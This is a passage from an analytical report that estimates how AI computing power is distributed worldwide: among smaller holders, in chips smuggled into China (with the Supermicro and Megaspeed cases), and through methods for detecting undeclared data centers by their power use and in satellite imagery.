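| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | 23,536 Hoppers | 24,000 |
| SoftBank, Japan | 4,000 Blackwells | 10,000 |
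| Naver, South Korea | 4,000 Blackwells | 10,000 |
| E2E Networks, India | 1,024 Blackwells | 3,000 |

These eight holdings add up to about 200,000 H100e, less than 4% of the remainder in mid-2026. Public lists of clusters miss most chips of every kind. Air Street Press counts 460,904 Hoppers in operation, about 11% of those Nvidia has sold, and 200,000 of the counted chips are in Colossus 1. It counts about 120,000 Blackwells, although Nvidia had shipped 3 million by October 2025.

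Jensen Huang told investors in May that Nvidia's customers outside Hyperscale were "hundreds, thousands of companies", most with relatively small installations. He also gave 250,000 as the number of companies Nvidia hopes to sell to. His figure for current customers is a seller's impression, and no public source lists these companies or the number of chips each one has.

### Public supercomputers

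Governments and universities owned about 15% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in 2025, down from about 60% in 2019. Their share of the world's total was much smaller, because the dataset covers public machines far better than private ones.

The American machines in the data had 850,000 H100e in March 2025, or 75% of the total, so all the machines in the data had about 1.13 million. The public machines' 15% share comes to about 170,000 H100e. The world had roughly 9 million H100e at the time. Public machines therefore had about 2% of the world's computing power if the data included every large one, and under 4% if it missed half of them.

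The most powerful was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had 22% of the performance of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100e. JUPITER has about half El Capitan's performance.

The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. If all public machines have kept growing 1.9-fold a year since March 2025, they had about 500,000 H100e in December 2026, or 1% of the world's stock. A project at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago could raise this sharply with two planned systems, Solstice and Equinox, which would have a combined 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e.

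Of the remaining chips, those in public machines are the easiest to find. As Air Street Press points out, national computing centers publish exact chip counts, while outsiders have to estimate the size of private fleets.

### Universities

Individual academics have very few chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The sample was small and was recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack groups. The survey also asked what one person or project could use, so it is weak evidence of how many chips a whole university owns.

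Later evidence suggests that academic projects have grown but remain small. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from the main language-processing conferences. Over time, fewer papers reported using a single GPU and more reported using between 3 and 16, but papers reporting more than 32 stayed rare. Many papers omit these details, and at ACL, one of the largest of these conferences, only 40% gave both the type and number of GPUs.

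Much of the hardware is old. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a US National Science Foundation workshop at which one researcher reported having four V100s and two A10s. These six chips together provide only about half an H100e. Other researchers had one GPU each for trying out ideas and shared a handful of departmental servers, each with eight A100s, or about 2.5 H100e.

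A few universities have much more. The University of Florida's HiPerGator opened its AI section in 2021 with 1,120 A100s, or about 350 H100e. In 2024, Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s and the University of Texas at Austin one of 600. Even the Texas cluster has less than 0.05% of Colossus 2's computing power.

A search would have to cover many academic sites, even within one country. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 computing clusters at German academic institutions, ten of which serve only particular research groups. Many of the 87 are general scientific machines with few GPUs. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian project that serves only the humanities and has machines in both Graz and Krems. In the United States, researchers can apply for time on shared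 national machines through a program that has served more than 2,000 institutions. But researchers at the country's leading research universities used about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

Nobody has counted university GPUs worldwide, so any total is a guess. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions, most commonly A100s. At that ratio, a university with 700 users would have about 250 GPUs. If 2,000 universities worldwide had 250 A100s each, they would own 500,000 chips, or 160,000 H100e. This is about 0.3% of the December 2026 stock, and would be about 3% if the guess were ten times too low.

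### Dividing up the remainder

The estimates for each group give a rough breakdown of the 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Part of the remainder | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China | 660,000 | Epoch AI's model, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| The 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave in the US and Europe | Under 850,000 | An outside estimate that CoreWeave cites |
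| Tesla | 120,000 | Company statement |
| Public supercomputers and universities | About 400,000 | Partial lists, extrapolation and a guess |
| Other clouds, national projects and companies | About 1.3 million | Subtraction |

The largest entry is also the least certain, because errors in any of the others change it. It could be close to zero if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's interval and hyperscalers owned a few percentage points more than estimated. Only Tesla's figure and part of the figure for public supercomputers come directly from owners.

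### Gaming and workstation cards

Epoch AI's world total leaves out gaming cards, so they would add to the 45 to 50 million H100e. Their number is hard to estimate, partly because Nvidia stopped reporting graphics sales separately in 2026, as Tom's Hardware noted. Nvidia now includes these sales in Edge Computing, a category that also covers workstations, game consoles, robots and cars. The category brought in about $59 billion from February 2024 to October 2026.

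Gaming cards differ enormously in power, and only the most expensive have enough memory to be of much use for large models. Suppose that flagship cards accounted for 5 to 20% of Edge Computing revenue and that Nvidia received an average of $1,500 for each. Retail prices are higher, but Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to other companies that build the cards. The number of cards would be:

$59 billion × 5% ÷ $1,500 = 2 million

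$59 billion × 20% ÷ $1,500 = 8 million

The revenue is reported, but both assumptions are guesses. A middle value of 5 million cards seems reasonable, though it leaves out cards sold before February 2024, including nearly all RTX 3090s and many RTX 4090s.

Nvidia's specifications give the conversion to H100e:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 284 trillion | 0.14 | 24 GB |
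| RTX 4090 (2022) | 661 trillion | 0.33 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 838 trillion | 0.42 | 32 GB |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion | 1.00 | 80 GB |

At 0.4 H100e each, 5 million cards would have 2 million H100e. That is about 4% as much computing power as all AI accelerators in December 2026, and more than Colossus 2 has. The range of 2 to 8 million cards gives 0.8 to 3.2 million H100e.

This conversion overstates how useful gaming cards are. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. One server with eight H200s can hold it, but it would take at least 32 RTX 5090s, even without room for users' conversations. Gaming cards also read their memory more slowly. An RTX 4090 moves about 1 terabyte per second and an RTX 5090 about 1.8, compared with 3.35 for an H100.

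Splitting a model across many cards is also slow, because neither the RTX 4090 nor the RTX 5090 has Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. An H100 can send data to its neighbors at 450 gigabytes per second, while an RTX 5090 is limited to about 64 through the computer's ordinary expansion slot. Most cards are also the only one in a home computer, connected to other cards only through household internet. Their owners might still be able to train a large model together.

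Even the arithmetic rate in the table is higher than the cards usually reach in training. They reach their full 8-bit floating-point speed only when they add up results at 16-bit precision. Training usually needs 32-bit sums, which halve the cards' speed but don't slow the H100.

Nvidia's license for GeForce software, which its gaming cards need, has also prohibited use in data centers since late 2017, except for blockchain processing. This discourages established cloud companies from building large clusters out of gaming cards. The license does not slow the cards down, so it would not stop someone willing to break it.

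Still, many researchers use these cards in their work. In an index of AI papers that name the chips they used, Air Street Press projects 6,557 mentions of the RTX 4090 in 2026, which is 13% of all mentions and 43% as many as the A100. Apple's chips, found mainly in consumer computers, have 998, about twice as many as AMD's accelerators. The index counts papers that mention a chip rather than chips in existence, and the largest AI companies publish little about their own hardware.

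Workstation cards are closer to data-center chips. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, and roughly half the H100's 8-bit speed, though it too lacks the fast link. Nvidia said in May that strong demand for Blackwell workstations helped raise Edge Computing revenue, but did not say how many it sold. One hundred thousand such cards would add only 50,000 H100e, but each could run a fairly large model by itself.

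### Second-hand servers and rental marketplaces

Chips can also be resold, after which company accounts no longer show who has them. CoreWeave, for example, had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, which drew an average of only 588 watts each, including other computing equipment. Epoch AI infers that they were a mixture of A100s, gaming or workstation cards and other less powerful chips. It assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of them during 2023, but it has no record of what happened to those chips. Any that were sold could be anywhere, and some may have been scrapped.

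Some first owners keep their old machines for a new use. The University of Paderborn and Fulda University of Applied Sciences, for instance, let students use decommissioned computing systems.

High rental prices currently keep many old chips off the second-hand market. Nvidia said in May that the price of renting an A100 in the cloud had risen by nearly 15% since January. If rental prices fell, owners would have more reason to sell, and hundreds of thousands of A100s and H100s could move from a few large data centers to many small buyers. The number of holders could then rise quickly, with little change in the world total.

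Some small holders can be found through rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where individuals and small companies rent out their own machines, including ones with gaming cards. The number of listings is a poor estimate of the number of chips, because owners can list the same machine on several sites, or use a machine privately and never list it.

### A small share in many places

The smallest holders own little of the world's computing power but account for most of the places where someone would have to look.

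| Holders, December 2026 | H100e | Compared with the world's stock | Number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 3% | 1 |
| Public supercomputers | About 500,000 | 1% | Perhaps a few hundred |
| Universities | About 160,000 | 0.3% | Perhaps 2,000 |
| Flagship gaming cards | About 2 million | 4%, outside the stock | Millions |

Only the first row describes a site that outsiders have measured. The places in the other rows are guesses. Some universities also run public supercomputers, so those two rows overlap.

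The number of small companies with their own servers is even less certain. One percent of the December 2026 stock is about 475,000 H100e, or nearly 60,000 servers with eight H100s each. That 1% would belong to about 4,750 owners if they averaged 100 H100e each, or nearly 60,000 if they averaged one server each.

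## Estimating smuggled and unrecorded chips

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, and it tightened its rules in October 2023 and April 2025. These controls are the best available test of how well a determined government can keep track of AI chips. The US government has legal power over the companies that design most of them, and it has prosecutors, intelligence agencies and cooperative allies. Even so, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

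The test is imperfect, partly because American enforcement had little funding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, had about $55 million a year to enforce them, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. The United States also had no help from China, because selling the chips there is legal. A treaty that included China might solve that problem, but a worldwide ban would give many more people a reason to hide chips.

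### Estimating from reported diversions

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. One counts chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other counts chips that reached buyers in China. Each smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American rules generally allowed.

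The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest account for 89% of the computing power. One of these involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other, chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e).

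Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then cuts the total by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoints of these ranges gives:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 = 153,000 H100e

The last step accounts for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, so the midpoint total becomes 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100e. Its full Monte Carlo simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

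Nearly all of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. With the other inputs at their midpoints, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e and 10% gives 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the top of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

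### Estimating from sales inside China

Dealers inside China have to advertise to find customers, so journalists can count them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips the following month. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each:

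75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Some Chinese companies probably import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, so dividing by 0.82 raises the 2024 figure to about 146,000.

For 2025, the resale estimate uses a wider range of 20 to 200 dealers, because fewer articles counted them. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US government had blocked exports of even the weakened H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one dealer. For both years together, the median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

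Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a few very high values that pull the median up when the draws are averaged.

Averaging also narrows the interval, so that the top is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for diversion and ten for resale. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are largely independent, and they may not be. Both estimates depend heavily on what journalists and prosecutors can see, so smuggling that neither group detects would make both too low. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

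### Smuggled chips' share of the total

Each share below is China's official holdings of about 1.1 million H100e plus the smuggled chips, divided by a world total of 20 million H100e. The official holdings and the world total are both for the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Smuggled H100e | Share of China's computing power | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 21% | 1.5% |
| Median | 660,000 | 38% | 3.3% |
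| High end | 1.6 million | 59% | 8% |

Smuggling could therefore have been either a secondary source of China's chips or the largest one. Epoch AI rounds the median estimate to a third of China's computing power.

### Comparison with earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the CNAS estimate, which has a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from known cases, with separate calculations for small purchases from resellers and large orders by cloud companies. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their result to make a projection for 2025. Epoch AI put the estimates side by side:

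| Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It puts Hoppers at about 83% of the 2024 total (CNAS puts them at 67%) and Blackwells at about half of the 2025 total. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of smuggled chips grew by two thirds.

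The rough agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation, because Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers from the same source. Listings on Chinese online marketplaces provide a somewhat more independent check. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

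CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips provided 6% of the inference capacity (range 1% to 30%) and 10% of the training capacity (range 1% to 40%) that China acquired in 2024.

### The gap in the trade records

Mirror trade data, two countries' separate records of the same trade, provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

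The difference is $3.2 billion, which would buy about 140,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices implied by the Supermicro, Megaspeed and Financial Times figures. Even if all of it were spent on smuggled AI servers, it would account for only a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate. The remaining chips would have had to be shipped by other routes or under other descriptions.

Legal trade could also explain part of the gap. Malaysia makes many servers itself. TrendForce (2025) cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023 and that Supermicro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their next destination. If a company in Singapore bought a Malaysian server and resold it to China, China could record an import from Malaysia while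 Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore.

These servers do not necessarily contain restricted chips. Many are ordinary servers without accelerators, and until April 2025 some could legally have contained H20s, of which China imported almost $18 billion worth. Shipping and insurance costs, which often appear only in the importer's figure, are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. The trade data are therefore good evidence that Malaysia's export records are incomplete, but weaker evidence of how many AI chips those records omit.

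Most of the hardware entering Malaysia did not go on to China in this way. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports GPU imports of $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The whole two-year gap equals 28% of the imports over those sixteen months, and Malaysia's own large data centers needed many of the chips.

Malaysia's seizures have been small by comparison, with two in 2026 adding up to less than 1% of the trade gap. In June, customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes the other seizure, in October.

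They also came after American pressure. By March 2025, the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia later began to require permits for shipping American AI chips. On 16 November 2026, the BIS imposed licensing requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

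### Chips named in contracts and shipping records

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public documents for restricted chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The contracts date from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

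Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, that is about 450 chips. This brings the total that C4ADS traced to about 500, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The findings are strong evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, since they come from contracts and shipping records instead of anonymous dealers. But they don't show whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

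In November 2026, researchers reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces could show which chips a developer used but not where the chips were, and the developer may have rented them in another country.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reported that Liaw and Sun had been arrested and that Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors valued the servers at $2.5 billion or more, but in the indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached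 China, in April and May 2025. This is why Epoch AI's range is so wide.

Supermicro told reporters that it was not a defendant and had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. His trial has been moved from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

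In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. They include an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Sun's plea, which came after Epoch AI published its estimate, strengthens the evidence that the scheme existed but does not show how many of the servers reached China.

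### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the hardware at the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg's reporting, treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Some or all of them could instead have been in storage, in transit or at other sites.

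On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department replaced its Supermicro indictment with one that includes allegations about Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. The new indictment charges a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department calls Chang and Shao fugitives.

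The US Department of Justice has charged three tech executives over an alleged chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed, which appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The charges concern more than 1,000 servers (Inquisitr, 2026, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*). If each had eight GPUs, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the number missing from Megaspeed's sites.

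The new indictment could move Epoch AI's estimate in either direction. Epoch AI counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they appeared to involve different buyers and suppliers. If some of the servers in the Supermicro case were actually for Megaspeed, Epoch AI may have counted them twice. Removing Megaspeed would lower the midpoint calculation from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. But the charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and including all of them would raise it to 790,000.

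Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop later contrasted this statement with the prosecutions. According to Oreskovic, Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". By then, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

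Company inspections do not rule out diversion either. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in one $120 million order as diverted, even though the order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff.

Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). He estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. A complete record of chips inside China would not include the ones used remotely.

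### Classified, resold and stored chips

Chips can also be missing from public records without anyone breaking the law. Governments do not publish how many they have in classified systems, and there is no reliable public figure for any country. The world total should include these chips, as it does smuggled ones, but lists of owners and sites may not. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run separate data centers for classified American work, and estimates of their holdings do not show how many accelerators those data centers contain.

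Second-hand chips are hard to track because regulators may not learn of a sale. In 2025, CNAS recommended that BIS require notification when restricted chips are exported, re-exported or change owners, and that designers add location verification. Resale matters most for older chips, which make up about a quarter of the world's accelerators but little of the computing power.

Chips smuggled into China can also be sent on to other countries. WireScreen found several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, including one that says it got them from Malaysia. These are offers rather than confirmed deliveries, but they are a reason not to assume that a chip that reached China is still there.

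At the end of 2025, roughly 4 to 8 million H100e had been sold but were still awaiting installation, which is 6 to 12 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The owners usually know where these chips are, but an outsider cannot always tell a stored chip from a diverted one, as with the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites.

### What the interval means for finding every chip

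The interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is almost as much computing power as Colossus 2 has today. Public evidence cannot establish whether China had that much extra at the end of 2025.

Even the low end of the estimate, 290,000 H100e, was 1.5% of the world's stock. Locating 99% of the world's AI computing power at the time would have required much better information than the public had. At the high end, smuggling alone would have hidden 8% of the stock. The estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the stock has more than doubled since then. Epoch AI does not predict whether smuggling has kept pace. Looser export rules and the breakup of several large operations may have reduced smuggling.

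The US government may know more than it has said publicly. Prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers reached China about ten months before the indictment became public, and other investigations may still be secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that Washington has a credible secret estimate of China's computing power. Chinese authorities may also know where many of the smuggled chips are, since large data centers need land and electricity.

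## Finding data centers and tracking chips

A government that regulates the owners of AI chips can order them to say where their data centers are, so searching matters mainly for undeclared chips. Working chips use electricity and give off heat, and most search methods look for one or the other. How easy a site is to find therefore depends largely on how much power it uses.

### How much power chips need

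The table multiplies the number of chips by 1,472 watts, the IT power per H100 from the CoreWeave estimate. It compares the result with the average American household, which uses about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). The building types come from that paper and from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100s | IT power | American households | Building with similar power use |
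|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 20 | A fairly large shop or office |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,200 | A large hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,000 | A paper mill or large university campus |
| 100,000 | 147 MW | 120,000 | A very large refinery or steel mill |

About 16% of American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but only about fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more.

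IT power leaves out cooling, but servers also rarely draw their full rated power. Parshall starts from a rating of 1.28 kW per H100 in a complete server, assumes that the chips draw 80% of it, and adds 60% for cooling:

16 × 1.28 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 = 26 kW

This is close to the table's 24 kW. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and note that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a new site needs about 60% less power than one with the same computing power built two years earlier, so the number of H100e that can go unnoticed keeps rising.

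The same ratio gives the power needed by the chips smuggled into China. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e consisted entirely of H100s, they would need 0.97 gigawatts (GW). But the estimate covers 466,000 chips, about 140,000 of them Blackwells. If the Blackwells are all B200s, at 2,080 watts each, and the rest are H100s, they would need 0.77 GW. The median estimate therefore implies roughly 0.8 to 1 GW, and Epoch AI's 90% interval implies 0.3 to 2.4 GW.

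A single site of that size would be almost as large as Colossus 2 and easy to see from space. If the same chips were spread over 1,000 sites, each would need about 1 MW, no more than a large hospital uses. Some were probably scattered this way, since one dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s need only 0.44 MW. Others may be in large data centers that analysts already know about, where images of the building would not show whether the chips arrived legally. Chinese utilities could look for unusual electricity use, but foreign investigators cannot normally read their meters.

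### Satellite, aerial and thermal images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can recognize a large data center's cooling equipment and other main features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters. Warehouses are a common source of false alarms because they have similar roofs and footprints, but they usually have only trucks and loading bays around the edges.

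The Federation's report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites can be reliably detected down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s by their conversion. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on a small building. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

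A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 12-meter container can hold 100 H100s and be cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The 10 MW limit rests on one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. A program that finds most known data centers could also wrongly flag many other buildings. If it flagged 0.1% of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States by mistake, inspectors would have 5,900 false leads.

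Aircraft can photograph details a few centimeters across and view buildings from the side, which helps somewhat in finding data centers with around 1,000 chips. But a hostile government can refuse them access to its airspace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists thermal imaging among the methods a country can use on its own. Thermal images can help show whether a building is running, but not what is producing the heat, so a factory with the same power use could cause a false alarm.

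Researchers disagree about how much images can reveal. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are a poor guide to the number and type of chips in a building or the power it uses. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but finds images useful for checking what companies say. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, company announcements did not always match the activity visible at the sites.

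### Electricity and permit records

Permits mostly help find large new data centers. Hospitals and factories also apply for generator permits, and a few servers in an existing building may need no new permit.

Utility records can reveal much smaller sites. Sacramento's electric utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, about a seventh of what 16 H100s need. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. That averages 24 kW per site, almost exactly the load of 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 measuring devices to compare the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, which is encouraging evidence for finding small loads, but the rest continued even though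 the utility controlled the grid and was losing money.

Parshall proposes two tests for chips that have their own electricity meter. One is average load, which rules out nearly all homes. The other is load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a group of chips in constant use stays close to 1.

The second test would cause false alarms at other buildings that run around the clock, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from such cases that even 100 H100s have no distinctive power signature. Parshall finds that very flat loads are rare among buildings that average more than 50 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings with measured loads, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. A computer model of buildings across the United States gave a far lower rate, about 7.5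 out of 492,000. At the measured sample's rate, about 3,700 of those 492,000 buildings would need inspection. The sample was not random and the model may smooth out unusual buildings, so the true number is uncertain, but 3,700 inspections would be feasible.

Power use on the grid can also provide evidence of chips. Turning on 16 chips abruptly raises the load on the neighborhood's power line by about 26 kW. On a line carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment causes jumps of 30 to 53 kW during the day, which hide the increase from the chips. At night, that increase is seven to eight times the background noise. Meters at several levels of the network make it detectable in the daytime too, because the readings below a point should add up to the reading above it. In data from the Caltech campus, comparing readings this way reduced the noise to about 4 to 5 kW.

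All these methods need meter data that the investigator can trust. Parshall's estimates are for a government searching its own territory, and they exclude power generated off the grid. Scher and Thiergart think a state might be able to generate substantial power in secret.

### How many inspections a search would take

Chips that share a meter with a larger customer are harder to find, and Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find them. The calculation assumes that the customer uses at least five times as much electricity as the chips, since a larger change in metered use would attract attention. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 H100s, but fewer than 1,000 use enough to hide 2,048.

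If *k* groups of chips are hidden among *N* possible sites and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one group is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

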